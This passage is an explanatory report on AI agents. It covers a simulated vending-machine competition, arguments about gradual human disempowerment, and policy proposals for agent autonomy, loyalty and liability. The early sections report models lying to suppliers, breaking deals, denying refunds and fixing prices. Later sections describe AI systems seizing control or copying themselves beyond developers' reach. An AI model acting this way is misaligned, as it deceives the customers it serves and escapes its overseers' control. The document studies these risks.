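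In a simulation reported in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements, told suppliers about better offers that did not exist, and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. Breaking an agreement among competitors to keep prices high may help customers, since such agreements harm them, but refusing a refund clearly does not.

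Dishonest agents have not consistently done better in these simulations. In April, Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds but lost to GPT-5.5, which did neither, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That article relies on Sam Altman, who had an interest in the result because he runs OpenAI, but dataqbs (2026) reports the same contrast in its summary of an interview with Andon Labs' founders. Distill Intelligence reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most runs and still underperformed. Anthropic separately confirms that Fable 5 justified price-fixing in a business test after describing it as unethical.

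Models given similar businesses therefore behaved very differently, which suggests that their training matters as well as the goal. To isolate the effect of profit, researchers would have to give the same model the same business with different goals, such as making the most money or covering costs while treating customers well, and compare how many false claims it makes under each.

The models in the August test reportedly knew they were in a simulation, and may have treated the lies as moves in a game. Andon Labs' co-founder still concluded that advanced models cannot be trusted to run real businesses without human supervision.

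### Would the effects survive in deployed products?

None of these experiments involved a product that customers use. Whether deception persists in such products probably depends on how often people discover it and what happens when they do.

Suppose a shop makes 1,000 sales a month with an honest AI assistant and earns $20 on each. An assistant trained to sell raises this to 1,063, in line with El and Zou's result, and the extra sales earn $1,260. If each return costs the shop $40, 32 extra returns would cost more than that. A company that counted returns and complaints during training would also teach its model to avoid claims that customers later find to be false.

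This correction fails when customers never discover the deception, for example when an agent leaves out a cheaper offer. Voters and social media users have even less protection, because a person who believes a false post has no purchase to return.

Existing safeguards may not stop agents from deceiving customers. The large reduction OpenAI measured was in attacks on computer systems, and a check that stops an agent from breaking into a server might still let it send a misleading sales message. A shopping agent could be much safer than the agents in the July tests and still learn to deceive its customers if its provider trained it on completed sales and did not check whether its claims were true.

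## Could people lose control gradually, without any AI system seizing it?

People could lose control gradually if they handed decisions to AI agents one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take those decisions back. No agent would have to break into a server or disobey an instruction. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Some evidence supports its early stages, but the case for the last stage, in which companies and governments pay less attention to what people want, rests mainly on theory and historical comparisons.

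### The argument in six steps

Suppose that insurance companies start using agents to handle claims:

1. Delegation pays whoever delegates. One insurer lets agents settle small claims because they are faster and cheaper than its staff.
2. Competitors have to follow. Other insurers must match its lower prices, even if their managers would rather keep people in charge.
3. People lose the skill and information to judge the work. Experienced assessors retire, nobody trains replacements, and managers see only the summaries that the agents write.
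4. Institutions come to depend on agents. Garages and hospitals submit claims through agents of their own, in volumes that no human office could process.
5. Withdrawal becomes too costly. An insurer that wanted its assessors back would have to spend years training them while competitors undercut it.
6. Institutions that no longer need people's work respond less to their interests. If most industries go the same way, companies need few workers and governments collect little tax from wages. Both then have less reason to keep the public educated and content.

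Each step makes the next more likely but does not guarantee it. An insurer could pay to keep some assessors in practice, and a government could look after people whose work it does not need.

### Christiano's slow failure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made an early version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought failure probably wouldn't look like a sudden takeover by a malicious AI. He expected AI to make people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, while progress on hard-to-measure goals fell behind. For example, software can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying different messages and seeing which ones work. Trial and error is far less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would help create the society he wants.

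Institutions would pursue measurable substitutes for what people want. A police force might aim to reduce complaints, at first by preventing crime and later by hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain. People would correct such measures for a while. Eventually the corrections would become too complicated for them, and they would hand the job to AI systems that also pursue something easy to measure.

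Christiano doubts that there would be a moment when everyone recognised the problem. People would be getting richer, and experts could reasonably argue that AI-run institutions were no worse than companies that already lobby against the public interest. Some states might slow down, but he expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that almost everyone doing anything in the world, including AI systems, would eventually oppose a reversal. Both points support the claim that people would lose too much by withdrawing. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he described a world in which very few humans understand the most important fields, which supports the claim about lost skill.

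The second half of Christiano's post is about AI systems that do seize control. Training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while that helps them. During a war or a serious cyberattack, many of them could fail or turn on people at once. A commenter objected that readers had concluded that these scenarios involved no robot armies. The commenter argued that if most military power is automated by then, AI systems with the wrong goals will control it. Gradually handing decisions to AI systems could therefore leave people unable to resist a sudden seizure later.

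### Why institutions serve people now

Christiano was describing what might happen if developers failed to make AI systems that try to do what people intend. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if each AI system followed its instructions.

Economies and governments serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and can afford it because an employer pays for the customer's work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI did nearly all work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and, with them,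 much of their influence as customers.

Kulveit and colleagues think this process could start just because people expect automation. A student who believes agents will soon translate everything has less reason to spend years learning a language. Employers then find fewer translators and have more reason to use agents.

Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose that people's spending starts at 70% of the economy and grows by 3% a year, while the whole economy grows by 10% because AI-run companies keep investing in more computing power. After 30 years, people would spend 2.4 times as much, but their share would have fallen to about 10%. Most would feel better off and might see no reason to object. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until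 many cannot afford basic necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture and government. In the past, an ideology that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without human followers. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can make an order fail if enough of them refuse it, but an automated police force would have no officers who could refuse.

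One institution might restrain another, as when a government regulates companies. But influence can also spread between institutions in harmful ways, as when the tobacco industry used its profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Government support for everyone who loses their job to AI could move the problem from the economy to politics, because those people would depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. A country that limited AI to protect its people's influence could also fall behind economically if other countries did not do the same.

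This account covers all six steps, but it offers mechanisms and comparisons instead of measurements. One of its own figures gives a reason to doubt it, since labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century, through the arrival of cars, electricity and computers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move into more complex ones, whereas AI could compete with people at nearly all kinds of thinking. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI will also do the new jobs that appear as old ones vanish. Rising wages would not settle it, because in the simplified model they present, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

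Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees an additional 50% chance of extinction through such a gradual handover. That figure is his personal judgement, and nobody has the data to calculate it.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) examines what happens when powerful people no longer need workers. The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some resource-rich countries to raise ordinary living standards less than countries with more varied economies do. A ruler who gets most of his money from oil gains little from educating the public. Political scientists call a country funded this way a rentier state.

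According to *The Intelligence Curse*, companies and governments that replace workers with AI would face similar incentives, with higher stakes. Their income would come from AI systems, so spending on education, salaries or welfare would bring them no return. Markets now reward investment in people, the essays argue, because people are both producers and customers.

The resource curse has important exceptions. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy with generous public services, perhaps because it had strong institutions before the oil money arrived. Countries whose citizens already have secure political power might cope with AI wealth in the same way. Drago and Laine doubt that this would last, and they warn that the curse could take effect while people were still trying to strengthen their institutions. AI could also reduce a state's need for its people more than oil does,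 because oil states still need them as soldiers, officials and workers.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) explores a similar outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, unlikely but very harmful, and thinks AI might instead create abundance and unprecedented freedom.

These sources support different steps:

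| Step | Who argues for it | What they offer as support |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation pays locally | Kulveit and colleagues | Economic reasoning |
| Competitors must follow | Kulveit and colleagues; Christiano | Economic reasoning and a scenario |
| People lose skill and information | Kulveit and colleagues; Christiano's talk | Reasoning about incentives to learn |
| Institutions depend on agents | Kulveit and colleagues | A comparison with the need for lawyers in dealing with the legal system |
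| Withdrawal becomes too costly | Kulveit and colleagues; Christiano | Reasoning about competition between countries, and a scenario |
| Institutions respond less to people | Kulveit and colleagues; Drago and Laine; Carvalho | Political economy and the comparison with oil states |

### What counts as losing control?

The term "loss of control" often refers to AI systems operating outside human control, rather than to the gradual loss discussed here. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses the term this way and lists it among the risks from malfunctions, next to unreliable performance. A clear case would be an agent that copied itself onto servers its developer could not reach, which might take only an afternoon. The report classifies effects on jobs and human autonomy separately, as systemic risks.

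Gradual disempowerment can happen even if every agent works as its makers intended, because the harm comes from the combined effect of many people's decisions to use them. There may therefore be no fault for engineers to find and repair. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as involving many agents. It describes small disruptions that slowly weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

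Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most discussions never establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A farmer with a great harvest will still go hungry if he cannot cook, so power over one thing does not ensure that people get what they want. They list four requirements, each of which could fail at the insurance company:

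- People must be able to set goals and change them. The directors can ask the agents for cheaper claims handling, but nobody knows how to ask for fairer decisions.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The managers see only the agents' own summaries, so they do not notice mistakes.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. After a storm, 20 remaining employees cannot review 10,000 disputed claims.
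- The goals of the parts must fit those of the whole. The claims agents minimise payments, while the company also wants customers to renew.

On this view, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone may stop them from reaching their goals. Chin and colleagues also treat control as a matter of degree that depends on whose control is meant, so the insurer's directors may be in control when its customers are not. Other researchers they cite add that a loss of control can vary in severity and duration.

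Their definition does not require direct control over AI, so a retired woman whose agent pays her bills exactly as she wishes is in control by this standard, even if she could no longer pay them herself. But control also includes being able to do without the agent, and she has lost that ability. This becomes a problem if the provider doubles its price or the agent stops working.

### How reliable AI could erode independence

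Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines a related idea in a mathematical model and finds that AI systems' need for people would not be enough by itself.

In their model, AI systems compete to multiply. Each copy either uses all its resources to multiply or gives up a fraction c of them to help people. In each period, with probability p, a shared fault disables all copies of a system, and people then restore some of them. Helpful copies multiply more slowly when there is no fault, but if people mainly restore the helpful ones, being helpful works as insurance against the next fault.

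Over the long run, the AI systems that grow fastest spend a share p/c of their activity on helping people, where p is the fraction of periods with a fault and c is the cost of helping. If faults occur in 2% of periods and the cost is 10%, the share is 20%. This assumes that people never misjudge which copies are helpful and that AI systems cannot recover from faults by themselves. The share falls if people make mistakes, and it reaches zero once AI systems' own ability to recover is about a fifth of what people can provide. Judging which systems are helpful also takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefit, each person is better off leaving the work to others.

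An appendix applies the same mathematics to people's ability to manage without AI. Keeping that ability costs people a fraction c_H of their offspring in a normal generation. A major AI failure occurs with probability p_H per generation, and only independent people have children when it does. If f is the share of people who stay independent, the population's long-run growth rate is

p_H × log(f(1 − c_H)) + (1 − p_H) × log(1 − c_H × f)

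which is highest when f = p_H/c_H, or when everyone is independent if that ratio exceeds 1. People therefore become less independent as AI becomes more reliable. The next table uses one of Lo and Zhao's examples, in which independence costs 30% and people can restrain AI systems only if more than 40% of them stay independent.

| Chance of a major AI failure per human generation | Share who stay independent | Enough to restrain AI systems? |
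|---|---|---|
| 30% or more | 100% | Yes |
| 15% | 50% | Yes |
| 6% | 20% | No |
| 1% | 3% | No |

In this example, a fall in the failure rate from 15% to 6% would look like a safety improvement but would leave people too dependent on AI systems to restrain them. Bainbridge saw a similar irony in industrial automation, where operators of the most reliable plants got the least practice.

The result depends on several strong assumptions. One is that children inherit their parents' tendency to rely on AI. Another is that a failure affects everyone who depends on AI, and that none of them have children. A third is that people's power over AI systems rises in proportion to the share of people who are independent of AI. The 40% threshold also depends on people never mistaking a harmful system for a helpful one. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative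 forecasts".

The part about offspring is hard to take literally. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, and a software failure is unlikely to stop everyone who relied on it from having children. The reasoning fits companies better. A company that keeps a manual backup pays for it every year, and if a serious outage comes only once in 20 years, the company may lose its customers to cheaper rivals before it needs the backup. But the model leaves out that companies can plan ahead and regulators can require backups.

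In the model, AI systems that cannot recover from failures without people cannot drive the human population to zero, because their own numbers would shrink as people became too few to restore them. The danger grows when AI systems can maintain themselves.

### Lost skill in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy has provided a direct test of whether people lose skill after working with AI. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021.

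Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. If both groups of patients were equally healthy, those rates would mean that doctors missed 60 more patients with adenomas in every 1,000 examinations.

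Patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the change, so the two groups may have differed. This is more likely because, even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the later period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Such software usually raises detection rates in trials, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Lost skill may therefore explain only part of the fall.

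The study gives moderate support to the claim that people lose skill. It does not show that the loss is permanent, and it provides little evidence about loss of control, because a hospital can respond by tracking each doctor's detection rate and scheduling regular examinations without AI, much as airlines make pilots practise in simulators. This works because detection is easy to score. An insurer would find it much harder to measure whether its managers could still recognise an unfair decision.

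### Trading after computers took over

In financial markets, machines have already become too fast for people to supervise. Common estimates are that high-speed trading firms accounted for around half of American share trading by 2010. Their programs reacted too quickly for a person to approve each trade.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators reconstructed this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. An investment fund used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value followed the share market. The program adjusted its speed to the volume of trading but ignored price and time. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

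An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and soon began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Regulators expanded the use of circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, a 7% fall in the main American share index triggered a 15-minute halt on four separate days.

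Circuit breakers restored some human control, because people had set the limits in advance and the longer halts gave them time to find out what was happening. But badly designed breakers can do harm. In August 2015, nearly 1,300 trading halts in individual American shares and funds made some of them harder to value. China abandoned a new market-wide breaker in January 2016 after four trading days, because it seemed to encourage investors to sell before the next halt.

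When a halt ended, the computers started trading again. Regulators did not return the market to human traders, which would almost certainly have made trading much slower and more expensive. Markets support the claim that speed pushes people out of individual decisions and, to some extent, the claim that it becomes too costly to stop relying on machines. They also show that people can depend on machines and still set limits for them.

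Trading was unusually easy to pause. A few exchanges could stop it for everyone, a price collapse was visible within seconds, and a 15-minute halt did society little harm. Hospitals or benefit offices that relied on agents could not close for long without harming people. A slow decline in the quality of their decisions would also not trigger an alarm designed to detect sudden changes.

### Owners and voters keep their legal power

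People do not lose their votes or shares when they lose their jobs. Politicians compete for the support of retired people, who do no paid work. Shareholders can replace a company's directors without knowing how its software works. If AI made the economy much larger, voters could demand that the government tax the gains and pay everyone an income. People would then still be customers, so companies would still have a reason to make what people want.

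Kulveit and colleagues reply that legal power can survive after it has lost most of its practical effect. Politicians might still pass the laws but depend on AI systems to write and explain them. Automated surveillance could also make protest ineffective, removing one of the public's last ways to enforce its rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution, despite its strong starting position. Christiano imagines investors whose advisers manipulate them into believing their money has changed something, and generals who find that an automated army ignores their orders.

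The aristocrats' decline shows that owning a lot of property may not preserve influence when the economy changes quickly, but they lost power to other people, so it does not show that people in general would lose it to machines. Retired voters are also an imperfect comparison, because they live in countries that still depend on millions of workers, many of whom expect to need a pension themselves. No democracy has yet had to function when most adults' work was unnecessary. Voters are therefore in the best position to protect their power while governments still need their work and taxes.

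### Honest agents could warn people

An agent that really served its user could warn them that people were losing control. It might tell an insurer that only three employees could still assess a serious claim without help, or advise a voter that a new law would weaken parliament. People in 2010 had no such adviser to explain how their markets were changing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests and keep up with fast-moving institutions.

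Warnings would help most where people lose control without noticing, and less where competition is the cause. Suppose that keeping its assessors in practice adds 5% to an insurer's costs. Even if its agent explains the long-term danger perfectly, the insurer will lose customers if it pays for this practice and its rivals don't. Every insurer could therefore reject the same good advice for the same reason.

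The warnings would also have to come from agents that people could trust. A provider that earns money when people delegate more has little reason to build an agent that tells them to delegate less. In the Anthropic experiment with 50 analysts, most adopted the agent's view even when the researchers had chosen that view at random. Honest agents could use such influence to alert people, but it would also make honest warnings harder to tell from misleading ones.

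Honest warnings could still make collective action easier. If thousands of companies and voters learned they faced the same problem, they would have a reason to support a rule that applied to everyone.

### Adoption may be slow and reversible

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They argue that building useful products takes longer than improving AI methods, and that adopting those products takes longer still. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge during a similar transition, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI systems. They also doubt that companies will hand important decisions to unreliable software, because failures are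 expensive and regulators can intervene.

Recent events give them some support. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, wider use of agents had not raised the share of firms reporting any effect on profit. JPMorgan, Citigroup and Schwab refused to let outside agents move customers' money, so institutions can evidently refuse when they see a risk to themselves.

Gradual disempowerment could still happen if adoption is slow, because slow change can be harder to notice. Some delegation has also been fast. The software company that He and colleagues studied greatly increased the share of its code changes that no human reviews in little more than two years, and Anthropic made automated approval the default for many Claude Code users on a single day. Both changes are still easy to reverse, since the company employs experienced programmers and users can change the setting.

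Returning work from agents to people becomes harder as experts disappear. Suppose an insurer needs 1,000 assessors, and each experienced assessor can train two new ones every two years. If 500 remain, the insurer can rebuild its workforce in two years. With only 50 it needs six years, and with 10 it needs ten years. During that time it would have to keep using agents it no longer trusted. Slow adoption gives people time to prevent this, but that helps only if they keep enough experts while the agents still seem to be working well.

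*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, also points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, the six steps might not all follow. Insurers could still lose their assessors to agents already on sale, because people can lose skills even if AI stops improving. But companies and governments would still need most people's work, and would keep much of their present reason to respond to those people.

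## Which rules and designs would change the incentives?

Companies give agents more autonomy, and may steer the customers who use them, because both can be profitable. Asking companies to stop will achieve little while that is the case. It therefore makes sense to judge a proposed rule or design by whose incentives it changes, who pays for it and what could defeat it.

### Banning full autonomy

The bluntest proposal is to ban the most autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems on five levels by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model produces text and has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, it chooses among functions that people have written and decides when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, so people no longer determine the list of things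 it can do.

The researchers, at Hugging Face, considered 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They found no clear benefit that only full autonomy would bring, and concluded that giving up more control creates more risk. For example, a developer can stop a fourth-level agent from contacting outsiders by leaving that function out, but a fifth-level agent could write the function itself. They also cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The researchers relied on a review of research and product descriptions, so their conclusions do not show how quickly risk rises from one level to the next.

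The proposed ban is hard to define. Codex and Claude Code write and run new code, which puts them at the fifth level. Mitchell and colleagues also describe full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exempt a coding agent in a sandbox. A shopping agent that could empty a bank account with a ready-made payment function would be at the fourth level and so remain legal.

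*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) instead draws the line at AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Almost every agent now on sale works towards a goal that a user or company gave it, so this ban would not affect most of the market. Legislators would have to choose between a ban that covers popular products and one that mainly guards against future systems.

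A ban on agents that never stop to ask for approval would help careful firms, because they would no longer lose customers to rivals that offer such agents. Users would have to spend more time answering requests for approval.

Without a ban, a less autonomous product can still sell where mistakes are expensive for the company or its customers. Anthropic's Claude Duet refuses to trade stocks even if the user approves, and the company evidently expects people to want the product anyway. Limits on routine work are harder to keep, since many Claude Code users switched off permission prompts long before Anthropic changed the default. A provider that insisted on frequent approval for such work would probably lose customers and gain little safety because of approval fatigue.

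### An AI that only predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of system, a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would generate theories that might explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Neither would pursue a goal in the world. If asked about electricity contracts, the system might estimate a 70% chance that a particular tariff would be cheapest over two years, but it would take no action after answering.

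Such a system could help scientists choose experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for ordinary agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause serious harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to build it. Donors gave LawZero about $30 million, which is roughly what OpenAI lost every six hours in the third quarter of 2026.

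As a separate product, Scientist AI would face Branwen's objection that an agent can give the same advice and then act on it. A programmer could also easily turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and having a scaffold carry out each answer.

The guardrail has better commercial prospects because it lets a provider offer more autonomy. Anthropic and OpenAI have already adopted automated checks that reduce interruptions. The provider would pay for extra computing at every step, but could recover some of the cost through longer runs. Accuracy is a harder problem, because a guardrail less capable than the agent may miss a harmful plan, and one trained on similar data may make the same mistakes as the agent. Its definition of harm would also have to include overpriced purchases.

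### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and financial advisers often have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put a client's interests ahead of their own. Stanford HAI proposes a similar duty for companies that develop or supply agents, starting in areas such as health and finance. The duty would fall on the companies because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay a judgment. Courts are unlikely to create this duty because the traditional law of agency requires the client to directly control the agent. Legislators would therefore have to create it.

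The proposal has four parts:

- A company would disclose commissions and other business relationships that could influence the agent's choices.
- It would not steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that seriously harm their interests.
- It would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
- It would obtain consent before certain high-stakes actions.

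Consent is probably the weakest protection of the four. In Yan's experiment, participants approved about half or more of the excessive actions an agent asked them about. Disclosure also helps little when users never see the offers the agent rejected. The ban on steering would protect users more, because it applies whether or not they are paying attention.

The duty would deter steering only if breaching it cost the provider more than steering earned. In the earlier vacuum cleaner example, steering cost the household $30 and brought the provider an extra $12.40. If one customer in 100 discovered the steering and recovered the $30, the provider would lose an average of 30 cents per sale and keep almost all of its gain. The penalty for each discovered case would have to exceed $1,240 to make steering unprofitable. Stanford HAI doubts that private lawsuits would be enough, since the harm is hidden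 and each customer loses little.

A regulator could do better by testing thousands of requests to see whether the agent favoured the sellers that paid more, then penalising the company for the whole pattern. Companies would lose some commission income and might start charging users for agents that are now free, but they could still charge every seller the same modest commission.

A company may be unable to guarantee that its agent is loyal, even if the company itself is. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, warns that keeping agents faithful and checking that they stay so is a very hard technical problem. The experiments with mock shops support this warning, since agents favoured some positions on a page though nobody had paid for this. Regulators could more easily enforce rules about what companies do, such as whether they accept higher commissions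 for better placement or train agents on completed sales.

### Making it easier to leave

The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026, makes broader proposals. Its co-author von Thun wants governments to stop large technology companies from favouring their own agents, make switching easier, ban invasive surveillance and require agents to serve their users. An earlier report by Sally Hubbard, summarised in the institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, also calls for audits. Hubbard would accept some agents that work for a corporation, as long as users know it.

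These proposals rely partly on competition to enforce loyalty. Colville (2026) argues in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that companies have more reason to treat users well when they can easily leave. In the earlier example, switching took six hours of the user's time, and the benefits took two years to make up for it. If an exported memory file cut the work to one hour, the benefits would make up for it in four months. The current provider would then have much less room to raise its price or give worse service.

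FitzGerald proposes letting users export their memories and chat histories in standard formats that people can read. France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined the same problem in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*. According to the news site Forkast, the opinion recommends that users be able to switch agents without losing much information or functionality, and that companies develop standards for agent shopping through an open process.

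Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, released in June 2026, would let users use their own agents on large online platforms. A platform with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to maintain a connection for independent agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Amazon could no longer reject an agent just because it had no agreement with the agent's provider. Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, keep records for the user and avoid benefiting at the user's expense.

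Goodman compares this to older telephone rules. In 1968 American regulators required the telephone monopoly to let customers attach devices made by other companies, and a 1996 law let people keep their numbers when they changed carrier. Both changes encouraged competition. But an agent's memory is more complicated than a telephone number, and a new agent may interpret the same notes differently.

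Platforms would pay to build the connection and might lose advertising income when agents bypass their pages. Users could also face new security risks. Jacobs reports in *EU is considering new rules for cloud and AI* that Apple has argued European rules of this kind could send sensitive data to untrusted companies. Apple benefits from keeping its products closed, but a file describing someone's health, finances and habits would attract thieves.

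Europe's main law on powerful platforms, the Digital Markets Act, may cover some agents. A review in April 2026 declined to add generative AI to the services that the law regulates, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. However, the law already covers virtual assistants, and Jacobs reports that the European Commission was considering whether some AI systems count as such. Jacobs lists Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet among the companies the law regulates, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so the law might restrict Muse but not dots.

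Coverage would not solve the problem of steering either. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) identify 15 objectives that can lead a platform away from independent advice, and find that the Digital Markets Act restricts some ways of ranking products but does not regulate the power to steer itself. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* raises the opposite concern, that rules written for older platforms could soon be outdated. For instance, a detailed rule about the order of search results would be of little use when an agent shows no results.

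In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar doubt that regulating the large companies' agents is enough, and call for "agent advocates" that users control. This would require public access to computing power and capable models that the platforms do not own, as well as open standards and market regulation. Taxpayers would probably pay much of the cost, and a publicly supported agent would still have to be good enough for people to choose it over a free one inside WhatsApp.

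### Making someone pay for the harm

In 2023, when few agents could complete much work, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues proposed in OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes.

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Each party can blame the others, because the developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval, the user could have withheld permission to spend money, and the airline could have checked that a person wanted the ticket.

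The principle ensures that somebody is accountable but doesn't specify who. Wells Fargo's new terms arguably satisfy it by holding the customer responsible, although the provider can do more to make the agent reliable. To reduce mistakes, the law would need to place more of their cost on whoever can prevent them cheaply. Shavit and colleagues suggest that responsibility could vary by case. A doctor using a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more of it than a patient using a similar app at home, where the app's maker might bear more.

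Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The person suing must still prove the rest of the case.

Insurance could turn a provider's liability into a regular premium that is higher for careless providers. In the earlier example, a provider's million users lost $10 million a year to mistaken payments, and spending $3 million a year on better checks would have halved that loss. If the provider were liable for all of it, an insurer might charge about $10 million a year without the checks and $5 million with them, plus its own costs. The provider would then save $2 million a year after paying for the checks. It would probably pass part of the remaining premium on to users, who would in effect share the cost of protection.

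Insurers may struggle to price the risk, however. Car accidents are mostly independent, so an insurer can roughly predict how many it will pay for. But one faulty update could make a million agents send money to the wrong place on the same morning. Insurers might exclude such disasters or demand very high premiums, and governments would then have to decide whether to cover the largest losses.

### Identifying the agent and its owner

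Liability also depends on tracing an action to somebody, which is difficult when an agent logs in with its user's password. Stanford HAI wants agents to carry digital credentials that would let a bank verify who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised. The credentials could expire when the task ends. An agent with permission to pay one electricity bill then couldn't empty the account, even if it misread its instructions.

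*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper by Chan and colleagues, treats identification as part of a larger set of shared systems that would operate outside the agents. The paper compares these systems to the protocols that secure web traffic. They could link an action to a user, certify how an agent behaves, report incidents and reverse some harmful actions. For example, a bank might hold an agent's unusual payment for a day so that the customer could cancel it. Such systems would reduce losses even when nobody could establish who was at fault.

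The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started work on standards for agents in February 2026, including how agents prove their identity. Warner's draft would direct NIST to develop temporary, revocable credentials, but Stanford HAI points out that it would not require companies to use them. Companies also have a reason to refuse, as Perplexity did when it avoided identifying its shopping agent because Amazon could then have blocked it. Identification is therefore more likely to work if identified agents also have a right of access, so that they do not lose business to disguised ones.

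Knowing the user's name may also not be enough when many agents share a job. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who asks an agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults systems from several companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one decided to use that connection.

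Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" to mean linking an action to a person, and "thick identity" to mean identifying a lasting AI actor with consistent goals. They think the law will need thick identity when agents act without any human knowing enough to stop them. They propose an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Every official action would need a digital certificate that traces back to the company and its owners.

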